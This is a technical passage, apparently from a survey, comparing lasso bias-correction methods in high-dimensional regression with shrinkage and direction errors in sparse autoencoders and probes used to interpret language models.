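They then found the text that most strongly activated the best single neuron or latent for each phrase. This text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder latents, but almost never for neurons. The test is strict, since a neuron that responds reliably to a phrase would still fail if other text activated it more strongly. But such a neuron doesn't represent only that phrase, and neither did the early-layer neurons for "social security".

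Two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B, trained with different methods, had about the same probing AUC on the phrases, but the most activating text contained the right phrase in 21.7% of cases for one and 2.6% for the other. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that sparse probing is unsuitable for finding out which concepts a transcoder represents.

### Telling a sparse concept from a dense one

Three further tests could distinguish the two versions of the opening example. The last row of the table assumes that the network itself reads f using the best linear predictor.

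| Test | f in ten neurons | f in all 10,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| R² of a probe on the best ten neurons | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| R² of a probe on ten others, after deleting those | 0 | 0.91 |
| R² of a probe on the best 100 neurons | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Share of f that the network can no longer read after losing the best ten | All | 0.1% |

*Bad estimation, good prediction* tried the deletion test by fitting a lasso, deleting the predictors it selected, and repeating until there were five separate sets. On simulated data with 10,000 predictors and three factors, several of the sets worked, although the prediction error on new inputs rose from 0.152 for the first set to 0.165 for the second and 0.279 for the fifth.

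The paper used the activity of 4,948 genes in 289 breast tumours to predict whether the cancer would spread within five years. The lasso's first set, which contained 26 genes on average, had an AUC of 0.654. The second set had an AUC of 0.675, so the genes in the first set were not essential. The AUC fell to 0.593, 0.521 and 0.516 for the next three sets, approaching the 0.5 expected from guessing.

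The paper also repeated the test with the *elastic net*, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties and tends to keep more predictors. The elastic net's first set averaged 859 genes, and its AUC fell only from 0.693 to 0.649 over five rounds. The genes left after the lasso's early rounds therefore probably still contained useful information, but a probe needed hundreds of them to extract it. Running the deletion test only with very sparse probes can make a dense signal look sparse, in this case as if only a few dozen genes mattered.

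The test can also make a sparse concept look dense. Suppose an SAE has one perfect latent for French text and thousands of latents for individual French words. After we delete the French latent, a probe could still identify French from many separate sets of word latents. We can check for this by keeping the French latent and adding the word latents to the probe. They would not improve on a perfect French latent, whereas in the dense example, adding a second set of ten neurons raises R² from 0.91 to 0.95.

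But if the French latent is noisy, the word latents will help correct its errors, and the best predictor will use many of them. *Bad estimation, good prediction* makes a similar point about genes. Even if only one gene in a correlated group directly affects the outcome, the best predictor may need the others too. So a regression on imperfect latents can have a dense coefficient vector even when the concept is simple.

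Increasing the probe's size should also help, because accuracy stops improving once the probe includes every relevant neuron. In the dense example, the unexplained variance is 1/(q + 1), so it roughly halves each time the probe's size doubles. This improvement is easier to see in the unexplained variance than in R², which has little room to rise after the first ten neurons.

Kantamneni and colleagues plotted AUC for probes with 1 to 512 latents. On almost all of their tasks, AUC kept rising with the number of latents, usually fairly smoothly, though some tasks had a sudden jump. We would expect this if the labels depend on many latents. It could also happen if the SAE had split one concept among many latents, or if the ranking put several redundant latents ahead of a useful one. Kantamneni and colleagues ranked each latent separately, which does nothing to avoid redundant choices.

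Deleting neurons from a probe's inputs shows where information is available, but the network may not use all of it. To find out what it uses, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect on the model's behaviour. When Gurnee and colleagues set a single French neuron to zero, loss on French text increased by 8% in their smallest model but only 0.2% in their largest. The largest model has over 40 times as many neurons, so others may carry the same information, but its French neuron may also matter less. Removing larger groups of neurons would help to distinguish these explanations.

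Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder latents that closely matched these neurons. Removing the contributions of those latents reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, while removing those of less closely matched latents had no strong effect. This is much better evidence of a sparse representation than probing accuracy, although the model can apparently still do some addition without the closely matched latents.

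## What can bias correction do in regression when the signal is dense?

A lasso coefficient can be wrong because of shrinkage (the penalty pulled it toward zero), omission (the lasso left out other predictors that matter) or confounding (something unmeasured affects both the predictors and the label). A method that corrects one of these errors may do nothing about the others.

For example, take 10,000 samples with a noise variance of 1, and a predictor whose true coefficient is 0.316. At the universal threshold, the lasso shrinks this coefficient by 0.043. Suppose the predictor also has a correlation of 0.02 with each of 1,000 others, which the lasso omits and whose coefficients are 0.01. Its estimate then includes part of their effect and rises by 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.2, or nearly twenty standard errors. In this case, removing the shrinkage would make the estimate worse.

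### Refitting after selection

The simplest remedy for shrinkage is to use least squares to refit the predictors that the lasso selected. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-lasso. The *relaxed lasso* refits them with a smaller penalty instead of none. The *adaptive lasso* runs the lasso a second time and divides each coefficient's penalty by the size of its first estimate, so large coefficients shrink very little.

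These methods work well if the lasso has selected the right predictors. In the earlier example where ten coefficients carried the whole signal, refitting reduces the total squared error from 0.019 to about 0.001. When 10,000 equal coefficients of 0.01 carry the same signal, the lasso selects about five of them, and refitting sets those to about 0.046, more than four times their true value. The others stay at zero, so the total squared error is still about 1.

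Another approach is a penalty that levels off for large coefficients, such as SCAD. *De-biasing convex regularized estimators and interval estimation in linear models* (Bellec and Zhang, 2019) reviews bounds for such methods. Each large coefficient adds only about σ²/n to the error, where σ² is the noise variance, but each smaller nonzero coefficient can still add order λ², as with the lasso. In a dense signal, nearly all the coefficients may be small but nonzero.

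### The debiased lasso

The *debiased lasso* corrects every coefficient, including those that the lasso set to zero. It uses the fact that the lasso's residuals still contain the signal that the penalty removed. At the lasso's solution β̂,

(1/n)Xᵀ(y − Xβ̂) = (λ/2)g

where gⱼ is the sign of β̂ⱼ if β̂ⱼ is nonzero, and lies between −1 and 1 otherwise. If the predictors are uncorrelated in the sample, adding the left-hand side to β̂ exactly cancels the shrinkage and gives the least-squares estimate. If they are correlated, the residuals' correlation with one predictor partly reflects errors in the coefficients of others. The debiased lasso therefore multiplies the correction by a matrix M:

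β̂ᵘ = β̂ + (1/n)MXᵀ(y − Xβ̂)

Ideally, M would be the inverse of the sample covariance matrix Σ̂ = XᵀX/n. But when there are more predictors than samples, Σ̂ has no inverse, so M can only approximate one. Banerjee, Saunderson and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Debiasing of the LASSO Estimator*, describe a common method that solves p optimisation problems, one for each coefficient. The jth problem finds the row m of M that minimises the variance mᵀΣ̂m while keeping every entry of Σ̂m within μ of the corresponding entry in the jth column of the identity matrix. Banerjee and colleagues prove that if the predictors are uncorrelated in the population, the same correction can usually be computed exactly by regressing the residuals on each predictor separately and multiplying the result by 1 − μ.

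To see how well the correction works, substitute y = Xβ + ε, where ε is the noise:

√n(β̂ᵘ − β) = MXᵀε/√n + √n(I − MΣ̂)(β̂ − β)

*Debiasing the Lasso under Weaker Tail Assumptions* (Voltarelli and Oliveira, 2026) derives the same decomposition from the lasso's optimality conditions. The first term, a weighted sum of the noise, is approximately normal, and its variance can be estimated. If the second term, the remainder, is small, a 95% confidence interval for a coefficient is its estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, as in ordinary regression.

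Each entry of the remainder is at most √n times the largest entry of I − MΣ̂ times the sum of the lasso's absolute errors. The largest entry is of order √(log p / n), by the choice of μ. The sum is of order s√(log p / n) when s coefficients are nonzero and the noise variance is 1. The remainder is therefore at most of order

√n × √(log p / n) × s√(log p / n) = s log p / √n.

With n = 10,000 and p = 16,384, log p is 9.7. If all constants are one, the bound reaches 1 at about s = 10, where the remainder could be as large as the noise. For s = 100, lowering the bound to 1 would take nearly a million samples. The lasso's squared error, of order s log p / n, reaches 1 only at about s = 1,000. Valid confidence intervals therefore seem to require a much sparser signal than accurate estimation does.

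The usual theory also assumes that extreme values of the predictors are very rare. Voltarelli and Oliveira show that this assumption is unnecessary if the analyst first rescales each predictor to have mean zero and variance one. Without the assumption, s must be smaller than n^(1/2 − 1/q − 1/r)/log p, where q and r are larger when the data have more finite moments. With q = r = 8, the limit in the example falls from about ten nonzero coefficients to one.

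### The degrees-of-freedom adjustment

The bound on the remainder adds up worst cases, so the debiased lasso might still work where the bound doesn't guarantee it. In *De-Biasing The Lasso With Degrees-of-Freedom Adjustment*, Bellec and Zhang (2019) study the method's limits when the predictors are Gaussian and their true covariance matrix Σ is known. They find that the correction becomes too small when the lasso selects many predictors.

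Let z be the part of a predictor that the other predictors cannot explain. The correction takes the inner product of z with the residuals, which should reveal how far off the predictor's coefficient is. But the lasso has already fitted the labels using ŝ selected predictors, which span ŝ of the n dimensions. Only a fraction 1 − ŝ/n of z's squared length lies outside that span on average, so the correction removes only that fraction of the bias. The remedy is to divide by n − ŝ instead of n:

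β̂ᵘ = β̂ + Σ⁻¹Xᵀ(y − Xβ̂)/(n − ŝ)

This is called the *degrees-of-freedom adjustment* because ŝ measures how many degrees of freedom the lasso uses. If the lasso selects 100 predictors with 10,000 samples, the unadjusted method leaves 1% of the bias, which hardly matters. If it selects 2,000, the unadjusted method leaves 20%, so a coefficient that the penalty shrank by 0.043 is still too small by 0.0086, nearly one standard error.

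The leftover bias can be larger when we estimate a weighted sum of coefficients, because their biases can add up. If the squared weights add up to 1, shrinkage of order √(log p / n) in each of s coefficients can bias the sum by √s times as much. The unadjusted method leaves a fraction of about s/n of this bias. Divided by the standard error, which is about 1/√n, the leftover bias is of order s^1.5 · √(log p) / n, which reaches 1 near s = n^(2/3) if we ignore logarithms. Bellec and Zhang prove that the unadjusted method fails for some sums beyond this point, and that the adjusted one works for every sum as long as s/p and s log(p/s)/n go to zero.

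The table gives the bounds on the remainder for n = 10,000 and p = 16,384, again with all constants set to one.

| Nonzero coefficients s | Standard bound | Known covariance, unadjusted | Known covariance, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 9.7 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 97 | 5.8 | 0.53 |

Much of the improvement comes from knowing the covariance matrix. Bellec and Zhang cite a proof that if the matrix is unknown and has no special structure, no method can estimate a coefficient to within order 1/√n once s is much larger than √n/log p (about ten in this example). But if each predictor depends on only a few others, the adjusted method can estimate these relationships and handle more nonzero coefficients.

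### Confidence intervals without sparsity

Even the adjusted lasso needs s log(p/s) to be much smaller than n. But Bellec and Zhang's paper on convex regularised estimators removes the sparsity assumption when p/n stays bounded, the predictors are Gaussian and their covariance matrix is known. If there are fewer predictors than samples, its theorem allows any convex penalty. Otherwise the penalty must be strongly convex, as in ridge or the elastic net. The lasso penalty is not strongly convex, so it needs extra conditions.

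The correction has the same form as before, but the degrees of freedom now measure how strongly the fitted values respond to changes in the labels. For ridge, they are the sum of d²/(d² + nλ) over the singular values d of X. After the correction, most coefficients and weighted sums have approximately normal errors. For a single coefficient, the standard error is about

√((σ² + prediction error)/n)

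where the prediction error is that of the original estimate on new inputs, excluding label noise. In other words, whatever the original estimate failed to learn acts as extra noise.

In the earlier example of 10,000 coefficients of 0.01, with 10,000 samples and independent Gaussian predictors, ridge has an error of 0.62, so each debiased coefficient has a standard error of √(1.62/10,000) = 0.0127. If one coefficient were 0.1 instead, it would be almost eight standard errors from zero and easy to detect, despite the other 9,999. A coefficient of 0.01 is less than one standard error from zero. About 1,200 of the 10,000 would be significant at the 5% level, compared with 500 if every coefficient were zero. A researcher who reported these 1,200 as the relevant predictors would be selecting them mostly by noise, since all 10,000 are equally important.

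Such intervals can all be valid while the estimated vector as a whole is useless. If every coefficient has the standard error above, the total squared error is

(p/n)(σ² + prediction error),

which is at least pσ²/n. With a noise variance and total squared signal of 1, ridge's errors from the earlier table become:

| p/n | Ridge | Debiased ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.62 |
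| 10 | 0.95 | 19.5 |

Setting every coefficient to zero would give an error of 1. Debiasing also increases the total error when the signal is sparse. In the ten-coefficient example with an orthogonal design, it turns the lasso's estimate back into least squares and raises the total error from 0.019 to 1. Setting the small debiased coefficients back to zero would fix this in the sparse case, but would bring back the assumption that small estimates are noise.

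This trade-off is unavoidable because shrinkage reduces the total error by adding some bias to each coefficient. Debiasing reduces that bias and increases the total error, so it is worthwhile for a question about one coefficient chosen in advance but not for recovering the whole vector.

*Spectrum-Aware Debiasing* (Li and Sur, 2023) replaces the assumption of a known covariance matrix with the assumption that the eigenvectors of XᵀX point in random directions unrelated to the coefficients. The method uses the eigenvalues of XᵀX, which the analyst can compute, and the coefficients can be dense. For ridge regression with penalty λ, the estimate (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy shrinks the part of the signal along an eigenvector with eigenvalue d² to a fraction d²/(d² + λ) of its size. The correction multiplies all of these fractions by the same number, chosen so that they average 1.

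Suppose that half the eigenvalues are 1.8, half are 0.2, and λ = 1. The fractions are 0.64 and 0.17, which average 0.40, so the correction multiplies them by about 2.5 to give 1.59 and 0.41. If the signal is spread evenly over the eigenvectors, these errors cancel on average. But a signal that lies entirely along the first group comes out 59% too large, and one along the second group 59% too small. The method therefore assumes, in place of sparsity, that the signal doesn't favour particular eigenvectors.

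Li and Sur tested this on five kinds of synthetic data with 500 samples and 1,000 predictors, about 30% of which had nonzero coefficients. Some datasets had correlated samples or predictors, and others had extreme values. The new intervals had close to the intended coverage, while the degrees-of-freedom adjustment performed poorly. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because Li and Sur ran the older one without the inverse covariance matrix its theory requires.

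A few very large eigenvalues also make the correction unstable. To handle these, and signals along particular eigenvectors, Li and Sur first regress the label on the leading principal components without a penalty, then debias an estimate of what remains. This worked well on predictors from real datasets, including stock prices, speech and images of faces, although the coefficients were synthetic.

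### What dense coefficients rule out

Confidence intervals for one coefficient don't require an estimate of the others. Zhu and Bradic (2016), in *Linear Hypothesis Testing in Dense High-Dimensional Linear Models*, avoid estimating them altogether. Their test asks whether a weighted sum aᵀβ equals some value g. With a known covariance matrix Σ, they split each input into x = az + w, where

z = aᵀΣ⁻¹x / (aᵀΣ⁻¹a).

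This makes z uncorrelated with w. The label is then

y = z(aᵀβ) + wᵀβ + ε

so the product z(y − zg) averages zero exactly when aᵀβ = g. The test checks whether its sample average is too far from zero. All the other coefficients appear only in wᵀβ, which acts as additional noise, so it doesn't matter how many of them are nonzero. The test can detect differences larger than order ‖a‖/√n.

For a single coefficient in the dense example, the noise variance is 2 instead of 1, and the standard error is 0.0141. This is only slightly larger than the 0.0127 from debiasing ridge, because ridge recovers little of a signal this weak. A test at the 5% level would detect a coefficient of 0.01 about 11% of the time.

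Zhu and Bradic extend the test to an unknown covariance matrix by estimating the split from the data. They prove that the false positive rate stays correct even when β is dense. But a test with the correct false positive rate can still almost never detect anything, so we also need to know how much power is possible.

Bradic, Fan and Zhu (2018), in *Testability of High-Dimensional Linear Models with Non-Sparse Structures*, answer this for a single coefficient. The difficulty depends on s′, the number of nonzero entries in that predictor's row of the inverse covariance matrix. This is roughly the number of predictors needed to explain the one being tested. If the other coefficients may be dense and their total squared size is bounded, the smallest detectable difference is of order

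1/√n + s′ log p / n.

Below this order, every test with the correct false positive rate performs essentially no better than rejecting at random. The lower bound applies to every alternative in a broad class, so accepting poor performance on a few difficult cases would not improve a test's performance on the rest.

A rough calculation gives the same second term. Suppose the tested predictor is linked to s′ others, each with strength √(log p / n), which is about the smallest strength detectable in the data. If those other predictors have coefficients of similar size, together they can create an apparent effect of s′ × (log p / n), which would be indistinguishable in the data from a direct effect of the tested predictor.

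With n = 10,000 and p = 16,384, the two terms are equal at about s′ = 10 if their constants are one. At s′ = 100, the second term is 0.097, nearly ten times the first. The constant in the lower bound is below 1/30, so these figures show how the difficulty grows, not which effects are undetectable in a real dataset. If s′ grows with the data and stays of order n/log p, more data may not make even a large effect detectable.

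Knowing the inverse covariance matrix removes the second term. Bradic and colleagues prove that multiplying the relevant row of that matrix by Xᵀy/n then gives an error of order 1/√n, however dense the coefficients are. They also construct a test that achieves the best possible rate when the matrix is unknown. Using it requires knowing s′ and several other constants, and they describe it as of purely theoretical interest.

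### Modelling the dense part

If a signal has both sparse and dense parts, another option is to estimate them together. The *lava* estimator writes the coefficients as b + δ, with a lasso penalty on b and a ridge penalty on δ:

minimise (1/n)‖y − X(b + δ)‖² + λ₁ Σ|bⱼ| + λ₂ Σδⱼ²

In an orthogonal design, lava divides small least-squares estimates by 1 + λ₂, as ridge does, and moves large ones towards zero by λ₁/2, as the lasso does. Suppose that ten coefficients are 0.316 and the other 9,990 are 0.01, with 10,000 samples and a noise variance of 1. The lasso's error is 1.02 at the universal threshold and 0.70 at the best threshold, and ridge's is 0.67 at the best penalty. With λ₁ = 0.043 and λ₂ = 1, lava's error is 0.51. Nearly all of that error comes from the 9,990 small coefficients, which lava estimates no better than ridge would if it were applied to them alone.

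Dense coefficients can also come from confounding. Suppose an unmeasured factor h with variance 1 adds h to every one of p predictors, each of which also has independent variation with variance 1. The factor also adds h to the label. The best linear guess of h gives each predictor a weight of 1/(p + 1), as in the previous section's example of a concept spread evenly over p neurons. The best linear predictor of the label therefore has coefficients

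βⱼ + 1/(p + 1).

With 10,000 predictors, confounding changes each coefficient by only 0.0001. But a lasso that keeps ten predictors has to represent the whole factor with those ten, and if we refit them by least squares, the factor adds about 1/11, or 0.09, to each coefficient. Debiasing methods that correct only for the penalty are not designed to remove this added bias.

*Factor adjustment* estimates h from the predictors themselves. Averaging all 10,000 gives h plus noise with a variance of only 0.0001, and the first principal component gives nearly the same result. Let eⱼ be what remains of predictor j after subtracting h. Then

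y = h(1 + Σβⱼ) + Σeⱼβⱼ + ε.

The analyst fits an unpenalised coefficient for the estimated factor and uses the lasso for the eⱼ. The factor's coefficient absorbs the confounding, so the coefficients on the eⱼ are the original βⱼ. Removing the shared factor also makes the predictors less correlated, which helps the lasso select the right ones. However, the analyst has to decide how many factors there are, and each must be strong enough to estimate.

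*Spectral deconfounding* does not require choosing a number of factors. A factor that affects many predictors produces an unusually large singular value in X. The *trim transform* lowers every singular value above the median to the median and applies the same transformation to the labels. The analyst then runs an ordinary lasso. With n = p = 10,000 in the example, the factor's singular value falls from about 10,000 to 80. This reduces the variance that confounding adds to the label from 1 to less than 0.0001, but it also removes more than half of the independent variation in each predictor.

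Lava also limits the strongest directions, but more gradually than the trim transform. For any b, the best δ is a ridge fit to the residuals left by b. Substituting this δ back leaves a lasso problem in which each singular value d becomes d√(nλ₂/(d² + nλ₂)), which never exceeds √(nλ₂).

Factor adjustment and trimming help only if the dense part lies along a few strong directions. In the example with 10,000 equal coefficients and uncorrelated predictors, no direction is much stronger than the others, so there is no factor to estimate and no large singular value to reduce. Lava can still use ridge on such a signal, but with n = p its error is at least half the signal.

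Lasso estimates after trimming still have shrinkage bias. The *doubly debiased lasso* corrects both this bias and confounding, one coefficient at a time. It regresses the trimmed version of a predictor on the others and uses the residual to correct the initial estimate. The remainder again depends on s log p / √n, where s now counts only the nonzero coefficients in the sparse part. The hidden factors can therefore make the total coefficient vector dense, but the direct effects still have to be sparse.

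Each hidden factor must also affect many predictors. If the factor in the example affected only ten of them, it would add 0.09 to each of those ten coefficients and nothing to the rest. A regression on the measured predictors would give the same result if the ten had real effects of that size.

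## Do bias corrections carry over to sparse autoencoders and sparse probes?

SAE researchers have largely fixed shrinkage, the simplest of the lasso's errors. An L1 penalty makes the activations of all active latents too small, and several SAE designs now correct this. Latents that point in the wrong direction are harder to fix, because rescaling a latent's activation does not change its direction.

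### Restoring the strength of active latents

Replacing the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstructions raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 25 to 40. In their 2024 post *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey cited this result and attributed the gap between activations and reconstructions to shrinkage. To correct the shrinkage, they learned a scaling factor for each latent after training.

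A scaling factor cannot fully undo shrinkage, because the penalty subtracts the same amount from every strength. If λ/2 is 0.1, a strength of 1 becomes 0.9 and has to be multiplied by about 1.11, while a strength of 0.2 becomes 0.1 and has to be multiplied by 2. Adding 0.1 whenever the latent is active would correct both. The latent would then output zero up to a threshold of 0.1 and the full strength above it, as a JumpReLU latent does.

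Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, found a way to learn this correction during training. In a gated SAE, one part of the encoder selects latents and another sets their strengths. The two parts share their directions but have separate scales and offsets, which makes the encoder equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder. The sparsity penalty applies only to the part that selects latents. Because a yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient, training penalises the positive values that determine the decision. Those values must also reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. Freezing the copy keeps the penalty from distorting the decoder's directions, and performance was worse without freezing.

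They measured shrinkage by a number γ, defined so that multiplying the SAE's reconstructions by 1/γ brings them as close as possible to the activations. For gated SAEs, γ was about 1. For L1 SAEs, it was below 1 and fell further as the penalty grew. In language models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as L1 SAEs to reconstruct activations similarly well. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes gated SAEs as a common baseline in recent work.

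Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a trained L1 SAE and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but gave a surprisingly small part of the gated SAE's advantage. The rest must come from better encoder and decoder directions. The L1 penalty therefore also affects which directions an SAE learns, and correcting the strengths afterwards does not improve those directions.

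### The refitting test

TopK SAEs avoid shrinkage by having no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* with an idea from the relaxed lasso. They recorded which latents an SAE activated on each input, froze the decoder, and recalculated only the strengths of those latents to minimise the reconstruction error. If a penalty has made the strengths too small, this recalculation should raise them on average.

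They did rise in L1 SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. Refitting reduced the reconstruction error in both and improved the language model's predictions when it ran on the reconstructions. But it closed only part of the gap between the two designs, which agrees with Rajamanoharan and colleagues' result.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy network with 32 features in 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of the features well and dropped the other 10. Both SAEs had 128 latents, with about four active at a time. Bal counted a feature as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity between its direction and some latent's direction was at least 0.9.

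| SAE | Features recovered | Error before refitting | Error removed by refitting | Average change in strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 77% | 0.0143 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 100% | 0.0106 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

With TopK, refitting removed most of the error without changing the average strength. This would happen if the encoder set some strengths too high and others too low. This mismatch is the amortisation gap, which remains even without shrinkage.

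The 91.2% reduction would lower the L1 SAE's average error to about 0.0013, well below the TopK SAE's original error. But the refitted L1 SAE would still have recovered only 77% of the features, because refitting doesn't change the decoder. Similarly, raising K from 4 to 13 in the TopK SAE cut the error to 0.0003, but the share of recovered features fell to 11%. An average input had fewer than two active features, so 13 was far too many.

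Refitting also cannot activate a latent that the encoder left at zero. In a later run of the same experiment, the TopK SAE with K = 13 had latents matching 18 of the 22 features, but three of those latents never fired when their feature was present.

### Why correct strengths do not give correct directions

Take the earlier example of two perpendicular features and an SAE that can use only one latent at a time. Squared error was lowest when the first latent tilted about 36° away from feature 1 and towards feature 2. If feature 1 is active alone with strength 1, this latent has a strength of 0.81, and the reconstruction is

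0.66 f₁ + 0.47 f₂

so it contains a substantial amount of a feature that is absent. Refitting changes nothing, because 0.81 is already the best strength for a latent pointing that way. The SAE also passes the shrinkage test, with γ exactly 1.

Regression has a close counterpart in omitted-variable bias, though the comparison is only an analogy and not an established result about SAEs. If a label depends on two predictors and we regress it on the first alone, the first coefficient becomes

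β₁ + β₂ × (the slope of predictor 2 on predictor 1).

Chanin and colleagues studied an SAE with one latent and two features, where the latent's direction became f₁ + (q₁ − q₀)f₂. q₁ is the probability that feature 2 is active when feature 1 is active, and q₀ is the probability that feature 2 is active when feature 1 is not. Their difference is the slope from regressing feature 2 on feature 1, so the two formulas match exactly in this simple case. The decoder in effect regresses activations on a set of latents that omits feature 2.

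The analogy also suggests adding latents or raising L0, just as a statistician deals with an omitted variable by adding it to the regression. Rescaling the biased coefficient would not help. But the analogy is incomplete, because the predictors in a regression stay fixed, while an SAE's encoder changes along with its decoder. Once a latent has absorbed part of feature 2, it may also start to fire on feature 2 alone.

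Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, correct a different fault, a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. If an activation is t times latent i's decoder direction dᵢ, a ReLU encoder with direction eᵢ and offset bᵢ gives

t⟨eᵢ, dᵢ⟩ + bᵢ.

In standard SAEs, many latents have an inner product ⟨eᵢ, dᵢ⟩ near 1, but a large group have one near 0 and seem to be training artefacts. Aligned training forces the inner product to equal 1 for every latent. This improved reconstruction and agreement between random seeds, and nearly all latents fired at least occasionally.

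An aligned latent can still shrink, since an offset of −λ/2 produces the same shrinkage as the lasso. Brzozowski and Chung therefore treat shrinkage as a separate problem and combine their method with *p-annealing*, which gradually replaces the L1 penalty with one closer to a count of active latents. On Pythia-160M, p-annealing alone left about 27% of latents permanently inactive, while the combination left almost none.

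Even this combination cannot make the encoder exact. According to the proof of the amortisation gap, an exact encoder requires the product of the encoder and decoder matrices to be the identity. Aligned training sets the product's diagonal entries to 1, but the other entries cannot all be zero when there are more latents than dimensions.

### Debiasing the code of one activation

The debiased lasso uses residuals to correct every coefficient, including those at zero. We can write the same correction for a single activation x with dictionary D and estimated code ẑ:

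ẑᵘ = ẑ + MDᵀ(x − Dẑ)

The simplest choice for the m × m matrix M is the identity. The correction then adds to each latent the inner product of its direction with whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. If x = Dz + e, the remaining error in strength i is

⟨vᵢ, e⟩ − Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩(ẑⱼ − zⱼ), summed over all j other than i.

Latent i's own shrinkage has disappeared, but errors in the other strengths leak in through the overlaps between directions.

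By the Welch bound, the largest overlap among 32,768 directions in 2,304 dimensions is at least 0.02. Suppose 200 features are active, the SAE underestimates each by 0.2, and every overlap has size 0.02. If the errors' contributions to the leakage all have the same sign, the leakage is 200 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.8, four times the original bias. If the signs are random, the leakage is about √200 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the correction removes most of the bias.

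No choice of M avoids this. MDᵀD has rank at most 2,304, and its diagonal entries must be 1 to recover each strength at full size, so its other entries must have a root mean square of at least 0.02.

The correction also makes the code dense. Before the correction, the total squared error is 200 × 0.2² = 8. After it, nearly all of the 32,568 inactive latents have small false strengths, and with random directions the total error rises to about 114. Setting the inactive latents back to zero would fix this, but refitting the active latents by ordinary least squares does better. If the SAE has picked the right 200 latents and there is no noise, refitting recovers their strengths exactly.

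The one remaining possible use for the correction is finding features that the encoder missed. The largest false strength would typically be about 0.24, so a missed feature with a strength of 0.3 would just stand out. But this assumes that the analyst knows the true directions. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, the directions of ReLU SAEs had an average cosine similarity with the true ones of 0.98 in the easiest setting and 0.78 in a harder one. If 200 features are active with strength 1 and the errors in their directions are random, they add a typical error of 0.06 to each corrected strength in the easiest setting and 0.2 in the harder one. An error of 0.06 is enough to hide the missed feature, and an error of 0.2 is as large as the shrinkage.

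The usual theory gives little reason to expect that bias corrections carry over. The standard condition for valid intervals, given in *Linear Regression from 1-bit Quantized Data* (2026), is that the number of nonzero coefficients must be small compared with √n / log p. For a single activation, n is the number of coordinates (2,304) and p is the number of directions (32,768), so this ratio is about 4.6, and using more text would not raise it.

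Two other assumptions fail. The version of the theory that Banerjee and colleagues review treats the rows of the matrix as independent random draws, but the rows of D are the coordinates of directions that training produced together. The intervals also require an estimate of the noise, because in the standard formula their width is proportional to the noise's standard deviation (*Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression*, 2026). An SAE's residual is not independent noise. It contains features the SAE has not learned, and Engels and colleagues could predict up to 72% of its variance from the activation.

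### Removing one dominant direction

Factor adjustment has a much more successful counterpart in SAEs. Language models produce *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that, in the middle layers of ten models, these values concentrate 70% to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component (PC1).

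This distorts the usual measure of reconstruction quality. If PC1 holds a share w₁ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

share unexplained overall ≈ (1 − w₁) × share unexplained outside PC1.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

It also affects which latents seem important. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with different random seeds and ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

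The explanation is that a TopK SAE can build PC1 in many equally good ways. Let v₁ be the direction of PC1 and w a direction perpendicular to it. One latent along v₁ is enough, but so are two latents at 60° to it on opposite sides:

t(½v₁ + 0.87w) + t(½v₁ − 0.87w) = tv₁

Different seeds lead to different combinations. If we delete one of the two latents, nothing cancels the other's component along w, so the activation changes in a direction perpendicular to PC1. In four models, removing only these perpendicular components did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latents.

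An L1 penalty would favour the single latent, because the pair has a total strength of 2t instead of t. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents with a match in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Removing the penalty prevents shrinkage but also removes a reason to choose one code over another when both fit equally well. This may be part of why Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than L1 SAEs did.

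Delisle and Tan propose a remedy, *bypass*, that keeps the SAE's objective unchanged. They subtract the mean and the PC1 component from every activation, train the SAE on the remainder, and add both back to its output. In every model where the top latents had matches less often than the dictionary as a whole, the share of top latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% for Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% for the other models tested.

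Bypass has a slight advantage in this comparison because it uses 64 latents plus a separate PC1 strength. With 63 latents, it kept 99.4% of the improvement on Qwen and 68–80% on three other models. Most of the gain seems to come from freeing latents. On tokens with massive activations, standard SAEs in three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions that overlapped with PC1.

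Bypass follows much the same steps as factor adjustment, but for a different purpose. Factor adjustment removes confounding between predictors and a label. An SAE has no label, and bypass is used so that the SAE doesn't have to represent something that has no unique sparse code. Subtracting PC1 also removes any part of the sparse features that lies along it, so the PC1 strength may contain traces of many features.

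Both methods work only when the shared direction is strong. Bypass changed little in the two Gemma models, where PC1 was weakest. It also did not help in the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 explained only 11% of the variance and 96% of the top latents already had matches.

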